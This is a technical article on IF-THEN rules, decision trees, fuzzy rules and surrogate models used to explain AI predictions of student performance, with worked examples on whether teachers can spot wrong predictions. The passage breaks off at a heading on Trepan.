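# Rule-based explanations of AI predictions of student performance, and whether teachers can use them to check the predictions

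## Student performance predictors and what it means for a teacher to check one

A student performance predictor is a program that estimates how a student will do in a course or degree while there is still time to change the outcome. Schools and universities use them mainly to find students who may fail a course or drop out. Some programs predict a numerical mark, and others predict only an outcome such as "pass" or "fail". Predictions of admission, career placement and student satisfaction are less common, according to *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, an introductory chapter on AI in education by López-Pernas, Oliveira and colleagues.

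A teacher or adviser who receives a prediction often cannot tell how the program made it. Many researchers therefore propose explaining it with IF-THEN rules or a decision tree, which a person can read without training in statistics. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-specialists, lists both among twelve forms that require no technical knowledge. But a teacher may read a rule easily and still not notice that the prediction is wrong.

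### What the systems use and who sees the result

The earliest predictors relied on demographic and administrative data. Once courses moved online, developers began using the logs of course websites, which record when a student opens a page, watches a lecture or posts in a forum. *A Minimalistic Approach to Predict and Understand the Relation of App Usage* (2025) lists studies that used other data, including Facebook activity, family circumstances and private tutoring. One of the listed studies combined ten weeks of smartphone sensing with students' own reports and predicted their grade point average to within 0.17. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, however, Choi, Lam and colleagues (2025) reviewed five years of explained predictions in computer science and other technical subjects and found that developers mostly used records of behaviour and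 past academic results, and mostly predicted grades or the risk of failing a course.

*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes how predictions reach student support teams and teaching staff through dashboards and alerts. The predictions usually concern a single course rather than a whole degree. A developer typically builds the predictor from earlier runs of the course and applies it early in the current one. López-Pernas and colleagues warn that predictors transfer poorly between courses, and sometimes even between one run of a course and the next. A predictor that worked well last year may therefore work poorly for this year's students, so somebody has to look at its predictions critically.

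### Classifiers, rules and explanations

A classifier is a model that assigns each student to a class, such as "will pass" or "will fail". It uses features, which are individual pieces of information about the student, such as a midterm mark or the number of days absent. A developer builds a classifier by running a learning algorithm on training data, which consists of records of earlier students whose results the school knows. The developer then tests the classifier on students from the same set of records who were left out of the training data, and counts its errors.

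Precision, recall and accuracy measure a classifier's performance in different ways. Suppose 40 of the 200 students in a course will fail, and a classifier flags 50 students, 30 of whom fail. Its precision, the share of flagged students who fail, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of failing students it flagged, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all students it classified correctly, is 85%, because it made 20 false alarms and missed 10 failures. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a classifier that predicted a pass for every student would be 80% accurate but identify no one who needs help.

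A white-box model is one whose whole decision procedure a person can read. Here is an invented example with a single rule and a default rule, which gives a class to every student whom no other rule covers:

```
IF midterm mark is below 50 AND days absent are more than 8
   THEN will fail
ELSE will pass
```

The same model as a decision tree looks like this:

```
Midterm mark below 50?
 |-- no  --> will pass
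 |-- yes --> More than 8 days absent?
              |-- no  --> will pass
              |-- yes --> will fail
```

The path through the two "yes" branches is the IF-THEN rule. The conditions along a path go into the IF part, and the class at its end goes into the THEN part (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). In a real system, an algorithm picks the questions and the thresholds.

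A black-box model is too large or complex for anyone to read directly. Examples include neural networks and ensembles that combine the outputs of many decision trees. Universities commonly use such ensembles to flag students at risk.

A global explanation describes how the model treats students in general, while a local explanation describes why it gave one student a certain prediction. The small tree above provides both, since the whole diagram is a global explanation and each path is a local one. For a black box, a developer has to generate the explanation separately, for instance by training a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the black box's outputs.

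SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, instead produce a feature-importance explanation, a list of features with the weight each had in a prediction. *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a tutorial by Saqr and López-Pernas that uses student data, describes both. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one student, and divides it among the features using a formula from game theory. It accounts for features that work in combination, but it needs a lot of computation. LIME makes many slight changes to the student's feature values and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple model to those results, which may miss some of the original model's complexity and may vary with the analyst's settings.

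The tutorial explains the prediction for one student using Break Down, a simpler relative of SHAP that adds the features one after another. The model's average predicted grade was 68.5, and it predicted 64.9 for this student. The student had posted in the course forum far less than average, which lowered the prediction by 2.8 points, and irregular posting lowered it by another 2.3. A high number of sessions on the website raised it by 1.1. The student had also read far fewer forum posts than average, which, oddly, raised it by 0.4. The figures depend partly on the order in which the method adds the features, so a teacher should not take them too literally.

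### Understanding, checking a model and checking a prediction

Here, a teacher understands the model if they can say what it would predict for a given student and why. A researcher can test this by hiding the prediction and asking the teacher to guess it. A teacher who understands the small tree will answer that a student with a midterm mark of 45 and ten days absent "will fail", and can name both the mark and the absences as reasons.

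Checking a model means noticing when it relies on an unsuitable feature. A teacher who sees the forum example might object that posting was optional in this course, or ask why reading less should raise a grade. Such objections may need background knowledge even when the features are visible. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. It made no reference to ethnicity, but it used surnames and places of birth, which lowered the chances of applicants from ethnic minorities. To see the problem in its rules, a reader would have had to realise that a surname can indicate ethnicity.

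Checking a prediction means noticing when it is wrong for a particular student. This is different from judging whether the model is sensible, because a sensible model still makes mistakes. In the tutorial's example, the model used eleven features, all from the course website, and overestimated the grade of one of the 57 students in the test group by almost 22 points.

Two students may both have a midterm mark of 45 and ten days absent, even though one was in hospital and has since recovered, while the other has stopped coming to class. The classifier must make the same prediction for both because their feature values are identical. The explanation will also be identical, since it describes how the classifier used those values. Only someone who knows about the illness has grounds to treat the two cases differently. A teacher who knows may still be wrong, because the student who was ill may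 fail anyway, but a teacher with no information beyond the model's features has little basis for correcting a prediction.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) describes the same difficulty in American courts. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do so themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A readable model would at least show them what it leaves out. It would help a teacher in the same way. A teacher who can see that the model already counts absences but has no information on health will know not to count absences again and to add what they know about the student's health.

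Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a program claims that there is a way out and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Their table of earlier studies contains 29 comparisons, and the explanation allowed this kind of verification in only five. In all five, person and program together did better than either alone. Three others showed such a gain, but it also appeared when people saw only the program's answer and its confidence. None of the 29 tasks concerned students' results, which seem hard to verify this way because nobody can check in March whether a student will fail in June.

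### Why ratings of trust or understanding are not enough

Schools want appropriate reliance from their staff, which means following predictions that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Over-reliance can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement with a program is little evidence of appropriate reliance by itself, since a person who accepts everything from an accurate program will do well without exercising any judgement. In the course of 200 students described earlier, a teacher who accepted every prediction would be right 85% of the time but would catch none of the 30 errors. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices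 and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI, so even the better-designed studies include few professionals such as teachers.

Such tests take effort, so many studies instead ask participants whether they trust or understand the system. The answers record opinions and do not show whether a participant could predict the model's output, spot an unsuitable feature or reject a wrong prediction.

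In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph exceeded a certain level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice either with a list of the ingredients it had recognised, which participants could reason from as they would from a general rule, or with pictures of similar meals. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient list (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale) and rated their understanding about the same in both conditions. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% with the pictures. A designer who relied on the trust ratings would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Ingredient lists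 are only loosely comparable to rules about students, but the warning against judging explanations by trust ratings applies to both.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether people could tell right advice from wrong, because it would cover following both.

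### The case for readable models, and the doubt

Rudin makes the best-known case for white-box models. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. A separate explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the original for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the user does not know which. It may also use features that the original never used. For example, a surrogate for a model based on age and criminal record might use race, simply because race is correlated with both. Rudin also disputes the usual claim that black boxes are more accurate. She finds that the difference is often negligible for tables of meaningful features, and she cites a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest as well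 as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. Records of marks and attendance are also tables of this kind. However, *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a survey of AI in education, holds that readable models often lose accuracy, and *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors should use whatever tool gives patients the best results on average, even an opaque one. Rudin's practical answer is to require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

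Readable models may persuade people without informing them. One reason is that a path through a decision tree can contain conditions that make no difference to the result, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) show in *No silver bullet*. Even the two-question tree above has this defect. For a student with a midterm mark of 40 and three days absent, the path contains both the low mark and the good attendance, but the mark is irrelevant because the tree predicts a pass for everyone with eight or fewer absences. A teacher who reads the path may well conclude that the mark affected the prediction.

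The other part is psychological. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. Those who saw a formula with just two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. Yet when the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the error less than people who could not, in three of the four experiments. The formula probably took up their attention, since the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. Written explanations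 made them follow the advice more but did not make its errors easier to detect. Neither study involved teachers, rules or student records, and a teacher who knows a student has information that someone pricing an unfamiliar apartment lacks. Still, the results mean we can't assume that a person who can follow a model will catch its mistakes.

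## How rule sets and decision trees are learned from student records

C4.5 and RIPPER are two algorithms from the 1990s that turn student records into readable models. C4.5 builds a decision tree by dividing the students into smaller and smaller groups, while RIPPER builds IF-THEN rules one at a time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes C4.5 as still widely used. Many researchers use the versions in Weka, a free collection of machine-learning programs, where C4.5 is called J48 and RIPPER is called JRip.

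Another invented course can illustrate how both rule sets and decision trees are learned. Of its 200 students, 50 failed and 150 passed, and the school recorded each student's midterm mark, absences and result.

### Growing a decision tree

C4.5 starts with all 200 students in one group and searches for the question that best separates those who failed from those who passed. It measures the separation with entropy, the uncertainty about a student's result when we know only which group the student is in. If p is the share of the group that failed, then:

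```
entropy = -p × log2(p) - (1 - p) × log2(1 - p)
```

Entropy is 0 when everyone in the group had the same result and 1 bit when exactly half failed. For the whole course, p is 0.25, so the entropy is 0.811 bits.

Now take the question "Is the midterm mark below 50?" Sixty students were below 50, and 36 of them failed. Of the other 140, only 14 failed. The information gain of the question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the size of the groups:

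```
below 50:      36 of 60 failed     entropy 0.971
50 or above:   14 of 140 failed    entropy 0.469

average after the split = (60/200) × 0.971 + (140/200) × 0.469 = 0.620
information gain        = 0.811 - 0.620 = about 0.19 bits
```

The group below 50 is more mixed than the whole course, but the question still helps because the larger group is now much more uniform.

The threshold of 50 comes from the data. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* explains that the algorithm sorts the students by mark and tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. The algorithm has no information about pass marks and would have chosen 53 if that had separated last year's students better, though a teacher may read 50 as the official pass mark.

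Information gain favours questions with many possible answers. A split by student ID number would put each student in a group of one and achieve the maximum gain of 0.811 bits, but would be useless for next year's students. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the "split information", the entropy of the group sizes. For 200 groups of one, the split information is 7.64 bits, which gives a gain ratio of 0.11. For the midterm question, it is 0.88 bits and the ratio is 0.22, so C4.5 chooses the midterm question.

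Numerical features have a similar advantage, because the algorithm can try many thresholds and one may score well by chance. Quinlan corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from the gain. If the 200 students had 61 different midterm marks, the penalty would be log2(60)/200, or about 0.03 bits. To test the correction, he added 20 features with random values to each of 20 datasets. This raised the uncorrected version's error rate by 12% on average. On the altered data, the corrected version's error rates were 10% lower than the uncorrected version's, and its trees were about a third smaller. J48 applies the correction unless the user turns it off. The experiment also implies that a feature can appear in a tree without being relevant, so a teacher who finds a question absurd may be right.

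After the first split, C4.5 repeats the search within each group. Among the 60 students below 50, the best question is whether they had 8 or more absences. Forty did, and 30 of them failed. Of the other 20, 6 failed. The algorithm stops dividing a group when everyone in it had the same result, when no question has any gain, or when the new groups would be too small.

A tree grown this way until no more splits are possible will usually fit accidents in the records, such as a good student's bad day. C4.5 therefore prunes the tree, replacing each branch that adds little accuracy with a single predicted class. By default, J48 sets the expected error rate of each final group, or leaf, higher for new students than for the students used to build the tree, especially if the leaf is small. A leaf of two students who both failed has an expected error rate of 50%, while a leaf of six who all failed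 has one of 21%.

Pruning makes a tree easier to read but can also remove something that a teacher would want to know. Suppose that 30 of the 140 students with a mark of 50 or above had 8 or more absences, and that 6 of those 30 failed, against 8 of the other 110. The risk is 20% in one group and 7% in the other. Since most students in both groups passed, a question about absences would lead to "will pass" either way, and C4.5 would prune it. The final tree is:

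```
Midterm mark below 50?
 |-- no  --> will pass   (140 students, 14 of them failed)
 |-- yes --> 8 or more absences?
              |-- no  --> will pass   (20 students, 6 of them failed)
              |-- yes --> will fail   (40 students, 10 of them passed)
```

J48 prints similar counts. In an example from mlr-org, a group that maintains machine-learning software, one leaf ends in "(43.0/1.0)", which means that 43 training cases reached it and one had a different class from the one it predicts. Another ends in "(3.0/1.0)", so there is less reason to trust its prediction. A dashboard that leaves out the counts makes the two leaves look equally reliable.

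### Growing rules one at a time

RIPPER uses sequential covering. It finds one good rule, removes the students it covers, and searches for another rule among the rest. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, designed RIPPER to work quickly on large and noisy datasets.

For each rule, RIPPER randomly assigns two thirds of the remaining students to a growing set and one third to a pruning set. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers everyone, and then adds the condition with the highest gain. This gain differs from the one in C4.5. Weka's *Class JRip* gives it as:

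```
gain = p × (log(p/t) - log(P/T))
```

Here T is the number of students the rule covered before the new condition and P is how many of them failed, while t and p are the same numbers afterwards. For simplicity, we can use the whole course instead of the growing set. "Midterm below 50" then scores 36 × (log2(36/60) − log2(50/200)), or about 45. Adding "8 or more absences" scores a further 30 × (log2(30/40) − log2(36/60)), or about 10. The formula counts only the students the rule covers, whereas C4.5 has to find a question that works for the students who answer it either way.

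RIPPER keeps adding conditions until the rule covers no passing student in the growing set. The result is usually too specific. Suppose it adds a third condition, "never opened the reading list", which happens to exclude the last few students who passed. RIPPER then turns to the pruning set and checks whether the rule would do better without its last condition or conditions. It scores each version by (p − n)/(p + n), where p is the number of covered students who failed and n the number who passed:

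| Version of the rule | Failed | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm below 50 | 12 | 8 | 0.20 |
| ... and 8 or more absences | 10 | 3 | 0.54 |
| ... and never opened the reading list | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |

RIPPER deletes the reading list and keeps the other two conditions. Cohen dropped an earlier formula for this step because it scored a rule with 2,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect cases higher than a rule with 1,000 correct and one incorrect. In a school, the earlier formula would have produced far more false alarms.

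The finished rule covers 40 students. RIPPER removes all of them, including the 10 who passed, and looks for another rule among the remaining 160, of whom 20 failed. JRip stops when no failing students remain, when the new rule is wrong at least half the time, or when the rules and their exceptions together take too many bits to write down. It then tries two replacements for each rule, one built from scratch and one that extends the existing rule, and keeps the version that gives the shortest description. Suppose that it finds no second rule worth keeping for this course. Everyone who remains then falls under the default rule:

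```
IF midterm mark is below 50 AND absences are 8 or more
   THEN will fail
ELSE will pass
```

The tree and the rule set make the same prediction for every student:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The model classified 170 of the 200 students correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would reach 75%. The rule adds ten percentage points, but the gain would probably be smaller for new students, because the algorithm chose the conditions to fit these 200.

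### What a teacher sees when the prediction is wrong

The teacher sees the same explanation for all 40 flagged students, that the midterm mark is below 50 and the student has 8 or more absences. This is true of every one of them, including the 10 who went on to pass. The explanation doesn't distinguish a student with a mark of 12 and 30 absences from one with a mark of 49 and 8 absences, unless the system also displays those values. If the system displays how many flagged students passed and failed, the teacher can see that one in four passed, but not which ones.

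The 20 students whom the model missed are a harder case because the rule set contains no reason for predicting that they will pass. They fall under the default rule, just like the 140 who did pass, and the only explanation is that no other rule applied. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that explaining such a prediction requires negating every other rule. This is easy with one rule, since the student must have a mark of at least 50 or fewer than 8 absences, but with ten rules the teacher would have to find an unmet condition in each.

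A decision tree avoids part of this problem because every student follows a path to a leaf. Six of the missed students had a midterm mark below 50 but few absences, and they share a leaf with 14 students who passed. If the teacher sees the counts, they can tell that 30% of the students in this "will pass" leaf failed, which is higher than the 25% for the whole course. In the rule set, these students are among 160 with a combined failure rate of 12.5%, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

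Which class becomes the default depends on how many students passed. RIPPER writes rules for the rarest class first and leaves the most common one as the default, so the most common class gets only an "else", as *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) notes. *Predicting Student Academic Performance by Means of Associative Classification* (Cagliero, Canale and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for first-year engineering courses in Turin, where the default would differ between courses. In the first exam session, 1,394 students failed chemistry and 2,697 passed, so RIPPER would write rules for failing. In mathematical analysis, 2,577 failed and 1,515 passed, so RIPPER would write rules for passing, and no rule would explain why a student was predicted to fail.

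Missing values can also send a student to the default rule. In Cohen's version of the algorithm, a condition counts as unmet if the student has no value for that feature. A student who never took the midterm therefore does not satisfy "midterm mark is below 50", and the default rule in our example predicts "will pass", even though missing the exam is a reason for concern. A developer can prevent this by recording a missed exam as a separate feature.

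### Fuzzy rules

The rule in the example has a strict cutoff, so of two students with 8 absences, the one with a midterm mark of 49 gets the prediction "will fail" and the one with 50 gets "will pass". Fuzzy rules replace such thresholds with words, as in "IF activity is low THEN will fail", and a student can partially satisfy the condition.

A membership function determines the degree. Suppose a school measures activity on the course website on a scale from 0 to 100. Membership in "low" might be 1 at an activity of 0 and fall in a straight line to 0 at 50. Membership in "medium" would rise from 0 to 1 over the same range and then fall back to 0 at 100:

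```
membership

 1.0 | low       medium       high
     |    \      /    \      /
     |     \    /      \    /
 0.5 |      \  /        \  /
     |       \/          \/
     |       /\          /\
     |      /  \        /  \
 0.0 |_____/____\______/____\_____
     0           50           100
              activity
```

A student with an activity of 20 is "low" to the degree 1 − 20/50 = 0.6 and "medium" to the degree 0.4. If another rule is "IF activity is medium THEN will pass", both rules apply, and the system predicts "will fail" because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. The prediction still flips at an activity of 25, but the degrees show how close the decision was. When a rule has two conditions, the system usually multiplies their degrees or takes the smaller one.

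In *Fuzzy Hoeffding Decision Trees for Learning Analytics*, Casalino, Ducange and colleagues compared fuzzy and ordinary Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as new records arrive. They used part of the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), a public set of student records, and tested the trees on each new semester before training on it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model correctly ranks two randomly chosen records, one from each class. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

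| Semester tested | Fuzzy tree, leaves | Fuzzy tree, AUC | Ordinary tree, leaves | Ordinary tree, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of 2013 | 17 | 0.63 | 96 | 0.81 |
| First of 2014 | 17 | 0.90 | 249 | 0.89 |
| Second of 2014 | 19 | 0.90 | 362 | 0.89 |

The fuzzy tree was far smaller. It did much worse at first, when it had only one semester of records to learn from, but eventually did slightly better. A version with five levels per feature instead of three had 37 leaves and did better in that first test, with an AUC of 0.80.

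Casalino and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy tree is easier to interpret, but they judged this by its size and its use of words and did not ask any teachers. The words can mislead, because a teacher who reads the rule "IF (No. of assessment is MEDIUM) THEN PASS" can't know what counts as medium without seeing the membership function. The trees also made the final decision with a method called adaptive naive Bayes, which can use features that are not on the path, so a rule copied from the path may leave out part of what decided the case.

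In *Neuro-Fuzzy Systems for Learning Analytics*, Casalino, Castellano and Zaza (2022) used a hybrid of fuzzy logic and neural networks to produce fuzzy rules for the same dataset. They reduced the number of features to study the balance between readability and accuracy.

### Belief rule bases

A belief rule base is a set of rules written by experts and then adjusted using data. The THEN part of each rule divides belief among several outcomes. *The multi-parameter optimized belief rule base for predicting student performance with interpretability* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one to predict which of five grades, from "excellent" to "fail", a student will get. When both input features are at the "excellent" level, the experts' rule puts 90% of the belief on "excellent" and 10% on "good".

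The method requires a rule for every combination of feature levels. Li and colleagues used two features with five levels each, which gave 25 rules. A third feature would have raised the number to 125, and using all thirteen features in their dataset would have raised it to more than 1.2 billion. They kept only grade point average and absences, the two most important features in a preliminary analysis.

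A student's values usually lie between two levels. If the levels are at 0.25 and 0.50 and the student is at 0.40, the student matches the lower level to degree 0.4 and the higher to degree 0.6, much as in a fuzzy rule. With two features, up to four rules apply at once, and a formula combines their belief degrees according to how closely the student matches each rule and how much weight the rule has. A teacher who wants the reason for a prediction may have to read four rules and their weights.

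The experts' beliefs are a starting point. An optimisation algorithm then tries random changes to them and favours those that make the predictions more accurate. Li and colleagues warn that this can make the rules harder to interpret, because the algorithm doesn't check whether they make sense. They describe a rule that puts 40% of the belief on "excellent", 40% on "fail" and none on "pass", the grade between them. Such a rule might improve accuracy, but no teacher would describe a student that way.

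To fix this, they keep every belief within a range around the experts' value and allow only one peak in each rule. They measured interpretability as the distance between the optimised beliefs and the experts' original ones. This distance was 1.48 without the constraints and 0.29 for their full method, which also adjusts the levels. Average accuracy over twenty runs rose from 97.0% to 99.5%. A version with the constraints but no adjustment of the levels reached 97.9%, so the constraints do not seem to have reduced accuracy in those runs.

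These results need some caution. Grade point average already summarises a student's grades, so predicting the final grade from it is much easier than predicting failure early in a course. The constraints also did not always hold. In one rule, the experts assigned 40% of the belief to "fail", with a permitted range of 30% to 50%, but the published rule after optimisation assigns it 9%. And closeness to the experts is a doubtful measure of interpretability, because it does not show whether a teacher could follow the rules or whether the experts were right.

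### Where trees and rules run into trouble

Some rules are based on very few students, since J48 and JRip by default accept leaves and rules that cover as few as two. Cohen found that error estimates for rules that covered few cases were so unreliable that an earlier algorithm often stopped too soon. The main problem is that a small group can fit a rule by luck. In a course where a quarter of the students fail, the probability that three given students all fail is 1 in 64. An algorithm that compares 500 groups of three would find about eight in which all three failed by chance, and each could become a rule that looks perfect.

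Cagliero and colleagues prefer associative classification partly for this reason. It searches for all combinations of feature values that occur in at least a certain share of the records, whereas a decision tree is built one question at a time and may miss a good combination. A rule's support is the share of records that fit the whole rule. In the 200-student course, 30 students met both conditions and failed, so the rule's support is 15%. Its confidence is 75%, the same as its precision. Its lift is 75% divided by the overall failure rate of 25%, or 3, which means that students who met the conditions failed three times as often as the average student. On data from about 5,000 students, the associative classifier performed about as well as the best alternatives and better than decision trees. For predictions made before the first semester began, however, most of the methods were only about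 60% accurate.

When a model has many rules, their order can change their meaning. Yang and van Leeuwen give an example about flight delays. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and the next gives evening flights from large airports a 35% chance. A flight that leaves a large airport on a snowy December evening fits both. In an ordered list the snow rule comes first, so the evening rule applies only when there is no winter snow, and a reader couldn't tell this from the evening rule alone.

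RIPPER's rules have the same property when there are more than two classes. If it predicts "distinction", "pass" and "fail", a rule for failing may apply only to students whom no distinction rule covers. With only "pass" and "fail", all the rules before the default predict the same class, so they cannot contradict each other. Even then, RIPPER learns each later rule from the students the earlier rules did not cover, so the later rule's precision may be different among those students than in the whole course.

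*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that rules without an order may contradict each other, and that without a default rule some students may match none. Many programs settle contradictions by ranking the rules, for instance by accuracy, which reintroduces an order that the reader cannot see. Yang and van Leeuwen instead estimate the probability from everyone who meets the conditions of at least one of the overlapping rules, and their algorithm favours rules that roughly agree where they overlap. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva prove that a person can work out a rigorous explanation by hand if a rule set has no contradictory overlaps. The well-known programs they tested produced rule sets with contradictions or superfluous conditions.

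Rules from a single tree never contradict each other, because each student follows only one path, but they tend to be long. In *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules*, Matt, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) convert a tree for 150 iris flowers with four measurements each into nine rules with 34 conditions in total. Some conditions are easy to merge, since "midterm below 70 AND midterm below 50" just means "midterm below 50". Others are there only because the tree needed them to separate other students. More data often makes trees larger, and the ordinary tree in the OULAD comparison grew from 96 leaves to 362 in two semesters. Each path is still readable, but few teachers would read all 362. Experiments with readers have measured how quickly size becomes a problem.

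Class imbalance can hide students at risk. If only 5% of a course fail, a group in which 40% fail has eight times the usual risk but is still labelled "will pass" because most of its members pass. Imbalance also makes plain accuracy misleading, so Cagliero and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. In the 200-student course, the model correctly identified 60% of those who failed and 93% of those who passed, so its balanced accuracy is 77%, compared with 50% for predicting that everyone passes.

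A developer can also make each failing student count more during training. If each counts three times in the example, the 6 failures among the 20 students with low marks and few absences outweigh the 14 passes, and that leaf changes to "will fail". The question about absences now leads to the same class either way, so C4.5 prunes it, and the rule becomes "IF midterm mark is below 50 THEN will fail". Recall rises from 60% to 72% and precision falls from 75% to 60%. The explanation no longer mentions absences, even though the student records are the same. The change comes from the developer's weighting, so a teacher cannot conclude from the new rule that absences do not matter.

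Finally, some simple relations do not fit this form. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) gives the example of a diagonal boundary, where the class depends on whether one feature is larger than another. An ordinary tree compares each feature with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of many small steps. Sheh and Monteath consider the resulting rules no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

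The same would happen in a course where students fail if their second test is worse than their first. A teacher could state this rule in one sentence. A tree would need separate branches for students who scored above 80 and then below 80, above 70 and then below 70, and so on. It would still misclassify some students whose two marks are close together. If the developer adds the change between the two marks as a feature, the tree needs only one question. How readable a tree is therefore depends partly on whether the developer included the right feature before running the algorithm.

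## Rules used to explain a different model

In the examples so far, the rules made the predictions. Many systems instead predict with a black-box model and use rules only to explain it, so the rules a teacher reads are not the model that made the predictions.

Developers use rules to explain a different model mainly because that model may predict more accurately than rules would. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) holds that decision trees and other simple models often miss complex relations in the data and so predict less well. Rules also work badly on essays and other text. Many rule-extraction methods need only the model's outputs, so a university could also apply them to a commercial product whose workings are secret.

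### Building a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

A global surrogate imitates the black box for all students. To build one, a developer runs the records through the black box and replaces each student's real result with the black box's prediction. The developer then runs an algorithm such as C4.5 or RIPPER on the altered records. The algorithm searches for conditions that separate the students the black box flagged from those it did not, regardless of which students actually failed.

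Suppose a black box flags 50 of the 200 students in the invented course, and the surrogate is the same rule as before: "IF midterm mark is below 50 AND absences are 8 or more THEN will fail". The rule flags 40 students, 36 of whom the black box also flagged.

| Flagged by | Students | Of whom failed |
|---|---|---|
| Black box and rule | 36 | 28 |
| Black box only | 14 | 10 |
| Rule only | 4 | 2 |
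| Neither | 146 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. Here it is (36 + 146) / 200, or 91%.

Most of that agreement comes from students whom neither model flagged. A surrogate that predicted a pass for everyone would have a fidelity of 75% and explain none of the warnings. Teachers mainly need explanations for the warnings, but for 14 of the 50 flagged students (28%), the surrogate predicts a pass where the black box predicts a fail. If the dashboard shows the surrogate's reasoning for these students, it will contradict the alert.

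*ReasonX* (2026) describes fidelity for each leaf of a surrogate tree, which is more informative than a single figure. Here, the black box agrees with the "will fail" rule for 36 of 40 students (90%) and with the default rule for 146 of 160 (91%). Both figures look good, but the problem isn't visible in them because they group students by the surrogate's prediction. To find it, the developer has to start from the 50 students the black box flagged and count those the "will fail" rule misses, which is 14 (28%).

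Even in the 36 cases where the two models' predictions match, the surrogate may use features that the black box doesn't use, as Rudin warns. A teacher might then talk to a student about attendance when the prediction was based on website logins. Fidelity doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether the models' outputs agree.

### Why fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how often the surrogate makes the same prediction as the black box. It differs from accuracy, which is how often a model correctly predicts students' results. The black box in the example flagged 38 students who failed and 12 who passed, and it missed 12 failures, so its accuracy is 88%. The rule's accuracy is 85%, the same as when RIPPER learned it directly from the students' results. The fidelity of 91% is not enough to calculate either accuracy.

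Eight of the 36 students whom both models flagged went on to pass. For these eight, the surrogate matches the black box, and the teacher gets a suitable explanation for a wrong prediction. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat all 24 of the black box's errors. Two models can also have the same accuracy and still disagree often. If each were 85% accurate but made its 30 errors on different students, they would agree on only 70% of the students in the course.

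In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a related problem in models that predict numbers. Some surrogates closely matched a neural network but predicted the real values less accurately than simple linear models trained directly on the data. These surrogates had captured most of the network's behaviour, but not the part that made it more accurate than a simple model.

Explanations written as sentences instead of rules have the same problem. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to reproduce a black-box model's estimates about students and explain them in words. In simulations where they knew the right answers, the language model repeated the black-box model's errors "in confident and fluent prose". The quality of the explanations did not depend on whether the estimates were good.

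### Trepan

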